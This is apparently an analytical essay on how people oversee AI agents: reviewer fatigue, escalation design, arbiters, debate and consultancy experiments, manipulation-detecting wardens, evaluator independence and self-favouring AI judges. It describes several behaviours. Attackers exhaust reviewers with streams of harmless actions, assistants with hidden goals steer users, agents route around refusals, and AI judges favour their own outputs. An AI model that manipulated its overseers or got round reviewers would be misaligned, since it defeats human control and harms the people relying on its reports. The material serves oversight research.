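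Researchers have measured fatigue and loss of skill, but mostly in work other than overseeing AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies, research on how clinicians respond to repeated alerts, and a study of boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles. They also cite an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite different from checking an agent's work. Their evidence on AI agents comes from studies of how developers oversee coding agents and from self-reports, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit thread. It is therefore reasonable to infer from other settings that overseeing agents wears down people's ability to oversee them, while the training loop is a hypothesis.

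Code review provides more direct evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, using 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approval rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half, which suggests a growing queue. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

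Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved. The fall in comments doesn't show whether habituation is the cause, because reviewers usually comment less on changes they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show how well they review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that many commands were safe. Tests with known answers avoid this problem. Anthropic gave testers commands it knew to be dangerous, and according to the website Hyrax, they blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

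The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five in six dangerous commands. They may have missed some because prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script authorises whatever code it contains.

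Asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention will not reliably reveal reduced oversight. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) chose to check low-stakes work less, which can be sensible, but some accounts suggested that people had also reduced their oversight without noticing at the time.

### Whether more review is safer

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases could make a system less safe. Turan tests this in a simulation with 125 actions. A language model gives each action a risk score, and those above a threshold go to a reviewer. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further case, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 cases, she has a 60 per cent chance of catching a dangerous action that comes 45th, and a 20 per cent chance from the 65th onwards.

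| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety first rises and then falls as the system escalates more actions to its reviewer. At low rates, dangerous actions go ahead unreviewed. Above the safest rate, the extra cases are mostly safe, and they tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones reach her.

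Fatigue alone does not produce the fall. If the risk scores were no better than chance, each extra case would be as likely to be dangerous as any other. Even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones, so escalating everything would be safest. The fall would also disappear if she could take the riskiest cases first, because the extra cases would then come at the end. The company would have to hold actions until a batch had built up, so this suits a company that can tolerate the delay.

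Turan presents the curve as a modelling result that has yet to be tested on human reviewers. The simulation assumes how quickly reviewers tire and uses deliberately difficult actions, so its high failure rates do not describe a typical workplace. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study began with a catch rate of about 17 per cent. If every catch rate in the model were 17 per cent of its assumed value, the best share to escalate would stay the same. But for a reviewer with a capacity of 25, choosing that share over full review would raise the proportion of dangerous actions stopped by less than 3 percentage points, rather than 15. Clearer prompts might then help more than a better escalation rate.

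An attacker can also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. In the same model, again with a capacity of 25, if the system escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless ones give the malicious action a 40 per cent chance of approval. If it escalates only 26 per cent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire. A busy agent could unintentionally exhaust a reviewer in the same way.

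But fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In another group of Yan's experiment, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who had to approve every action, yet they blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. They had chosen "ask me" for 81 per cent of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some participants only for this group, which weakens the comparison. The study also took about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day. Still, the results suggest that a company should measure what reviewers catch before assuming that fewer prompts have helped.

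### What the remedies cost

Limiting checkpoints to irreversible actions is the most direct way to reduce the load. If 10 of the 30 cases each hour are irreversible, one reviewer can decide them in 40 minutes. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact, external, novel or uncertain.

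The drawback is that software has to sort the actions, and nobody reviews its mistakes. Yan had a language model classify tools from their descriptions and simulated a ban on each type of action. The bans missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent. Anthropic's classifier did better on dangerous commands but still missed 116 of 1,053 (11 per cent). Even when an error is reversible, somebody still has to notice it.

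A company can make mistakes less damaging by running the agent in a sandbox, which isolates its tools from the systems it could harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

An attention budget limits how many cases a reviewer receives in a given period. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long cases wait in the queue and how long each review takes. When the load exceeds the budget, the company slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. With one reviewer and a budget of 15 cases an hour, the company in the example could run only 20 of its 40 agents. To keep all 40 running, it could hire a second reviewer, or halve the escalation rate and let another 15 actions an hour go unreviewed. The budget makes the company choose openly between output, wages and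 risk, but managers may be tempted to base the limit on how many cases a reviewer can click through.

If an agent holds only the disputed action and continues with independent ones, a slow answer doesn't stop all of its work. In the example, each agent escalates a case about every 80 minutes. If each case stopped the whole agent, about half of the 40 agents would be idle at any time with one reviewer, but the backlog would level off at about 20 because stopped agents create no new cases. If only the disputed action waited, the agents would keep working and the backlog would keep growing by 15 cases an hour. A company that holds single actions therefore needs an attention budget too.

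Someone also has to work out which actions are independent of the one on hold. For example, Dana would lose the offer if the agent gave the renewal discount to another customer, even while the withdrawal message was on hold. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a refusal. A hold should therefore block the outcome, in this case Dana losing the offer, and not just one message.

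Seeded test cases measure whether a reviewer is still catching errors. The company plants known mistakes in the queue, such as a withdrawal for a customer who spoke to Dana yesterday, and counts how many the reviewer stops. The planted actions must be harmless if the reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed mistake could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

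At four minutes each, 20 test cases a week take 80 minutes and give only a rough measure. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors will usually catch between 12 and 19 of the 20, so a single low score may be due to chance. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers whose pay depends on the results might learn to recognise the test cases rather than the errors.

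Testing does not restore lost skill, so Reid and colleagues recommend that people keep making a share of decisions themselves. Dana could classify one in ten of her quiet accounts before seeing the agent's answer. She would lose some of the time the agent was meant to save, but she would stay in practice, and each disagreement would give the manager a case to investigate.

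## Arbiters who know less than the agent

When Dana and the sales agent disagree about an account, the manager who decides between them may know less than either. She did not hear the phone calls and has not read the records the agent read, and the agent can write a persuasive defence in seconds. She is acting as an arbiter, a third party, human or AI, who judges between an objection and the agent's defence. Can an arbiter who is less informed and less capable than the agent still judge correctly between it and a human objector?

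Accuracy alone doesn't show that an arbiter judges well. If an agent is right in 90 per cent of disputes, an arbiter who always sides with it is also right 90 per cent of the time, but she rejects every sound objection. A better measure is the gap between the share of sound objections she upholds and the share of unsound ones she upholds. The gap is zero if she always sides with the agent. It is also zero if the agent persuades her 70 per cent of the time whether or not it is right, because she then upholds 30 per cent of both kinds. In an experiment with equal numbers of sound and unsound objections, the gap in percentage points is twice the percentage accuracy, minus 100, so 75 per cent accuracy gives a gap of 50 points.

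### When rivals bring out the truth

Courts rely on each side to expose what the other leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works. Its analysis assumes that the parties' claims can be verified, so a party can mislead only by leaving things out.

A good enough decision-maker may make competition unnecessary, but she has to know which facts matter and what the parties want, and she has to draw inferences from what they leave out. If the manager knows that the agent can search calendars and earns points for clearing accounts, she can hold a missing search against it even if no rule requires one, because an agent whose search found no problems would have shown the results.

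A manager who does not know that the agent reads calendars will not notice the omission. Competition between interested parties can make up for her ignorance if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then has a reason to reveal facts that hurt the other. It can also do so if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. But Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for an uninformed or unsophisticated decision-maker. Outside these two cases, she needs both competing parties and sophisticated scepticism.

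When two sides have opposed interests, a fact comes out only if the side it helps knows it and can prove it. Suppose six facts bear on the account, three in favour of each side. The agent has read all six, but Dana knows only one of the three that favour her. The agent presents its three facts and Dana presents her one. The manager doesn't see the other two facts that would have helped Dana, even though the agent told no lies and the parties' interests are completely opposed.

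| What competition needs | In Dana's dispute |
|---|---|
| Parties can prove what they say | The agent can show a log, but Dana's phone notes are only her word until someone checks the phone bill |
| Parties want opposite rulings | This holds if the agent earns points for clearing accounts |
| The side a fact helps knows about it | This fails if only the agent has read the shared mailbox where the customer asked for a contract |
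| Both sides can present their case | This fails if Dana has ten minutes and writes badly |

Assigning the burden of proof can recover some of the information an arbiter lacks. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator's own investigation would leave him as well informed, on average, as they are. The advantage comes from allocating the burden of proof, which lets him learn something from contests that look inconclusive.

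Suppose half of all disputed accounts are dead. The agent can search every record, so when an account is dead, it can prove this 90 per cent of the time. When an account is live, Dana can prove it only 40 per cent of the time, because most of her calls leave no trace. So 5 per cent of all disputes involve a dead account that the agent can't prove is dead (0.5 × 0.1), and 30 per cent involve a live account that Dana can't prove is live (0.5 × 0.6). When neither side has proof, the account is therefore live in six cases out of seven, and the manager should decide in Dana's favour.

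When the agent bears the burden of proof, the manager upholds every sound objection and 10 per cent of the unsound ones, a gap of 90 points. When Dana bears it, the manager upholds 40 per cent of the sound objections and none of the unsound ones, a gap of 40 points. The manager knows the same amount about each account in both cases. But she needs a rough idea of what each side could have proved, and the agent must be unable to forge its evidence. The presumption behind the Horizon convictions put the burden on the side less able to prove its case.

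### Two advocates or one

AI safety researchers study a similar problem called scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system. In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a worker deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The sales manager is in one too if she asks the agent to explain its edit and calls nobody else.

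Supporters of debate expect it to favour the truth because a lie should be harder to defend than to refute. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The models arguing could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the arguments ran for three rounds.

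| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The AI judges in consultancies did barely better than they would have by believing everything they read. With debate, their gap between sound and unsound cases rose from 8 points to 52.

Khan and colleagues also made the arguing models more persuasive by having each write as many as sixteen arguments and using another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. In this setting, greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate when a model debated an equally skilled opponent, but less accurate when it acted as a consultant, with no opponent to answer it.

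Two features of the design probably helped the judges. The researchers had software check every quotation against the story and told judges to trust only those that passed, which made part of the evidence verifiable in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. They also capped the whole transcript at 900 words in both formats, so a side could not win by writing more. A manager could copy both features by accepting only log entries that she can open herself and giving Dana and the agent the same word limit.

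Much of debate's benefit comes from the judges not having read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But it reliably beat a judge answering alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on other tasks were mixed. Debate also conveys less than the text does. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges that could read the story scored about 92 per cent, so a manager who can read the relevant part of the log should do that before setting up a debate about it.

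### Debate when the judge lacks expertise

Many arbiters could open the log and still not understand it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to this one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their debaters had no secret document, and the judges lacked only expertise. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

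Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each argued for three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before reading the debate, then answered again afterwards. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The experiments produced 507 human judgements.

| Procedure | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
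| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate with one judge and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate.

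Part of the improvement from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent only brought the judges up to chance, which was 50 per cent. The final figure corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than chance. Pooling these judges with the people in the discussion groups, who also read debates before they talked, gives better evidence. Together they were right 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate. Debate therefore seems to help people judge arguments by a more capable system, but about two in five of their decisions were still wrong.

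Weighted voting does better because judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge at 90 outweighs two opposing judges at 40 each. In the pooled sample, judgements with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74 per cent of the time. The voting results come from recounting judgements from the same experiments, so they are not independent confirmation. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent among those who talked it over. A company with three managers available should probably ask them to read both sides and vote separately, without meeting to discuss the question.

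AI judges benefited less. When the researchers gave them no starting beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven did not reliably help either.

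In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. However, those judges also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing the models.

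Several AI judges were still more accurate than the people, even where debate had made them less accurate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, and that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks. Dana's phone calls are in no model's training data, so an AI arbiter in her dispute would not have that advantage. It might gain more from hearing both sides, as the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did, but a company would have to test that before relying on it.

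### Settling the disagreement first

An arbiter has less to judge if the parties can narrow their dispute before it reaches her. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two AI models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step where their answers diverge. After every exchange, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then the judge reads the transcript and decides.

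The researchers tried this on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two models was right. The judges were much weaker models that answered 19.6 per cent of the questions correctly on their own.

| What the judge read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

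Resolving the disagreement beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group of judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 points for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think strong judges can extract useful signals from a conflict that weak judges cannot follow.

The weak judges contributed little to this result, however. One of them accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the models in effect decided the question themselves. The better model of each pair had been right 64.6 per cent of the time before any discussion, and a judge who knew which one it was could have scored higher by always believing it. The procedure usually failed because both models settled on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. The judge then sees no dispute and has no reason to look further.

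Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, and they say a dishonest model would defeat both their procedure and debate. That assumption matters more when one party is a person. Dana might concede to an agent that argues fluently and has access to every record, and the manager would then receive a settled case with no sign of the objection.

Looking for the crux of a disagreement is useful even if the parties don't reach a settlement. Dana and the agent may disagree about whether the customer is likely to renew, which the manager cannot assess. If they agree that the answer depends on whether anyone spoke to the customer in the past sixty days, the manager can settle the matter by checking a phone bill. The safest version of this process for Dana would have the parties agree on the question and leave the answer to the manager.

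### What a single persuasive voice does to a judge

Most workplaces have no second AI arguing against the first, so evidence on a single AI advocate applies to them more directly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of the answer, models were about as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth.

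That is a problem for arbiters, who are often unsure. If the agent persuades an undecided manager equally well whether it is right or wrong, she will side with it equally often in both cases, however carefully she listens. Confidence does not reliably protect arbiters either. People in the study were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their initial answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong.

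Arguing for the truth gave human persuaders a larger advantage than it gave AI models. The study suggests that the advantage may be smaller for models because they are more persuasive in general, and that it could shrink further as they improve. Another possible explanation in the study is that models argue better for positions they already favour. In either case, persuasive skill favours the agent in any hearing where it is the only advocate.

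Telling the manager to look into the matter herself may not be enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each of two answers, read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

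After the research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that there was no choice but to lean towards its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Requiring participants to give an estimate before they saw the answer did not prevent the increase in confidence.

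Half of the participants also received research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73 per cent of the time, and the others 74 per cent. Neither group beat the 75 per cent they could have scored by accepting every answer unread. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39 per cent of the research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The manager should therefore be wary of letting the agent suggest how to check its own work.

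The participants were outsiders to surgery and the law, while Dana's manager knows sales. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker where checking is easier, and they did not test a full debate. Their result still suggests changing how an arbiter investigates. An arbiter who searches for anything that contradicts the agent can count finding nothing in the agent's favour, even if the search was poor. The manager could instead write down in advance what she would expect to find if Dana were right, such as two calls on the phone bill, and look for that.

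### An adviser for the weaker side

Companies can also strengthen the objector instead of the arbiter by providing an adviser. The adviser only needs to notice misleading arguments and tell the objector what to ask next, which is easier than working out who is right, as a neutral arbiter must. Its mistakes also do less damage than an arbiter's because the objector can ignore its advice.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested an adviser of this kind. The warden is a second language model that reads a person's conversation with an AI and sends the person private advice when it detects manipulation. It cannot block messages or see the first model's private reasoning.

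In the main experiment, 120 people each completed four tasks with an AI assistant: hiring a candidate, choosing a business strategy, picking an investment fund and deciding which files a coding agent could open. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund or gaining access to the user's whole home directory. The assistant was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each participant had the warden in all four scenarios or in none.

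People's decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. The first figure overstates the effect of manipulation because it includes people who would have made the same choice anyway, but this does not affect the comparison. The drop was 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 in file access, 38 in business strategy and 19 in hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

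The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the assistant had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Some of the inappropriate decisions were harmless, because people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the specific files it needed.

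A warden's value depends on how often the agent misleads people. If a manipulated decision and a lost good decision do equal harm, the warden helps on balance when the share of manipulative conversations exceeds 8.6/(8.6 + 35.0), or about one in five. Half the conversations in the experiment were manipulative. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about one in forty. Unless its false alarms become rarer, a warden therefore suits decisions where manipulation does more harm, such as granting access to files, better than routine ones.

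The adviser, or warden, does not have to be as capable as the agent. In simulations where AI models also played the person, manipulation succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden, 13.5 per cent with a weak warden and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the manipulator. A weak warden therefore provided most of the protection that a capable one did. False alarms had a larger effect in the simulations, where wardens cut honest agents' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. Telling the simulated person to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. Wachowiak and colleagues do not yet know whether people responded to the advice, the alerts or the warden's presence.

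A warden offsets the agent's persuasive skill but not its private information. Because it sees only the conversation, it could warn Dana that the agent had changed the subject when she asked about her calendar, but it could not tell her about a customer's message in a mailbox that neither of them had read. An adviser with its own access to the log could find that message and give Dana the fact she must be able to present for competition between the parties to work.

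### A person against an agent

None of these experiments reproduces a real complaint, in which a person opposes an agent and someone else decides.

| Setting | Who argues | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two equally capable AI models | A weaker person or model |
| Consultancy | One AI model | The person or model it is trying to persuade |
| Disagreement resolution | Two capable AI models that may change their minds | A weaker model |
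| Warden | One AI model, with a second advising the person | The person it is trying to persuade |
| Dana's complaint | An AI agent and a less fluent person with one decisive fact | A manager who knows less than either |

Debate assumes equally skilled opponents, but the agent argues better than Dana. She also knows something the agent may not, whereas both debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment had read the same story. The debate results could therefore overstate her chances because of the gap in skill, or understate them because one checkable fact may count for more than a good argument. In the warden experiment, a person did face an agent, but that person also made the decision and did not have to convince anyone.

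An experiment on this case would need disputes whose right answers the researchers know. They could build a set of customer accounts and have an agent retire some correctly and some wrongly. One participant would play the account manager who objects, and would receive a private fact, such as a note of a phone call. The agent would have the full records, including some facts that help the objector, and instructions to defend every decision it made. A second participant would read both sides and decide who is right. The objection would be sound in half of the disputes.

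The researchers could compare four versions: the objector argues alone, she argues with help from a private AI adviser, a second AI model argues in her place, or the agent bears the burden of proof. Swapping the labels on some of the arguments, so that the arbiter believes a colleague wrote the agent's text, would separate the effect of the agent's fluency from the effect of its reputation. Detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share of sound objections that arbiters uphold would require about 100 sound and 100 unsound objections per version, or about 800 rulings in total.

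Unsound disputes are essential for testing whether an adviser helps the arbiter judge correctly. If an adviser raised the success rate of both sound and unsound objections from 30 to 50 per cent, more people would win, but the arbiter would be no better at telling who was right.

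## Independence and binding power of an arbiter

An arbiter needs independence, so that neither side can influence the ruling, and binding authority, which is the power to make the ruling take effect. An arbiter who lacks independence may know that Dana is right and still rule against her, which can happen if the manager's bonus depends on how many accounts the agent clears. A ruling in her favor may also have no effect if only an outside supplier can change the sixty-day rule.

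### Five tests of neutrality

Nobody can inspect an arbiter's motives directly, but a company can check five conditions that make bias less likely.

| Test | What to check | Dana's manager |
|---|---|---|
| No stake in the result | Whether the arbiter gains or loses by the ruling | Fails if head office counts the accounts the agent clears |
| Appointment and pay | Whether either side can choose, reward or remove the arbiter | Fails, because the company that runs the agent employs her |
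| Own access to evidence | Whether the arbiter can get the records without going through either side | Passes if she can open the log and the phone bill herself |
| No shared model or training | Whether the arbiter relies on the same AI model as the agent | Passes, unless an assistant built on that model summarises the dispute for her |
| Freedom to publish | Whether the arbiter can tell others what she found | Fails if she may not tell the other account managers |

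A manager who fails some of these tests may still rule fairly, and may be good enough for a small dispute. Hard cases for most of the tests come from the AI industry, where in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside organisations work inside their offices and assess their models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of AI models and is one of OpenAI's assessors, could meet the equity condition and still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI as a possible buyer. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal, however, is also some evidence of Goodfire's independence.

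An evaluator's pay and appointment need separate checks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic.

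An arbiter with its own access to the evidence may still see much of it through an AI model, because there can be more than people can read. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another organisation spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. The magazine has a stake of its own, because its parent company has sued OpenAI.

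An assessor's freedom to publish has to allow for some delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Publishing a security hole immediately could help attackers. But if the delay lasts past a model's release, people have to decide whether to use the model without knowing what the assessor found. A deadline agreed in advance would give the company time for a fix without letting it decide how long the delay lasts.

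### AI judges that favour their own family

A company that wants an AI arbiter can choose one built by a different developer than the agent. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is worth doing, though it won't remove every bias against a human complainant.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not appear biased just for ranking a good answer highly.

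All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other models gave them about 4.7. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the other seven judges might be wrong about any one answer. But the eight models cannot all be right about their own answers, because the ranks in a list of eight must average 4.5 and the models gave their own answers an average rank of 3.4.

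Hiding the authors' names doesn't prevent the bias, since the judges in the main test never saw the names. Revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria left it almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. When the models judged simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024, and no judge scored its own output. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Predictability may be part of the reason. Judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect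 by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the bias.

They also warn against measuring bias by comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families. A family that writes better answers deserves more support, so its judge will look biased even if it is fair. By that measure, the Qwen judge seemed strongly biased and the Yi judge hardly at all. But when each judge's support for its own family was compared with other judges' support for that same family, both showed a lift of 7.6 points. A company that suspects its AI arbiter of bias should therefore have a second arbiter from another family rule on the same disputes.

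Some judges are neutral or even harsh towards their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour their own families after it controlled for quality, but a small Llama model marked its own work down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. Shared ancestry is therefore a reason to test an arbiter for bias, but it does not show how large the bias is.

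These experiments compare one AI answer with another, whereas Dana writes her own objection. Ansari and colleagues cite research in which AI judges preferred clinical answers written by AI to those written by people, largely because of the AI answers' length and language. Switching to another developer's model might not reduce that preference. In Ansari and colleagues' own data, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55.4 per cent of the time. An AI arbiter should at least rule on Dana's dispute twice, once with each account first, and pass the case to a person if the rulings differ.

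### Repeat players

A contest can be unequal even when the arbiter is perfectly neutral. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that repeat players, who go to court often, tend to do better than one-shotters, who seldom do, even under neutral rules. He attributed this advantage to what repeat players can do before and between cases. For example, someone injured in a car accident is usually a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player.

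| Advantage | What an insurer can do | Does it carry over to an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write the policy and build the file before any dispute | Yes, because the sixty-day rule and the log exist before Dana objects |
| Expertise and scale | Spread the cost of specialists over many cases | Yes, because another defence costs almost nothing to write |
| Familiarity | Get to know the court's staff | Partly, because the manager works with the agent every day |
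| Reputation | Make a credible threat to fight, since it will be back | Only if the agent or its supplier keeps a record of past disputes |
| Playing the odds | Risk losing one case to gain over many | Mostly for the company or supplier, which bears the total |
| Playing for rules | Settle cases that could set a bad precedent | Mostly for the supplier, which can choose what to contest |

An agent with no memory of earlier disputes cannot learn what persuades a particular arbiter. But a developer could give it that knowledge by training it on past rulings, and the training would reward arguments that win, whether or not they are right.

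Playing for rules can mislead even an arbiter who decides every case correctly. Suppose 100 account managers object to the sixty-day rule and 50 of them are right. The supplier quietly restores 40 of those 50 accounts and contests every other case. The arbiter then hears 60 cases, upholds 10, and concludes that five objections in six are unfounded. The people who got their accounts back have no reason to continue, and the rule keeps misclassifying other customers. The arbiter would see the true proportion if the supplier had to report settlements too.

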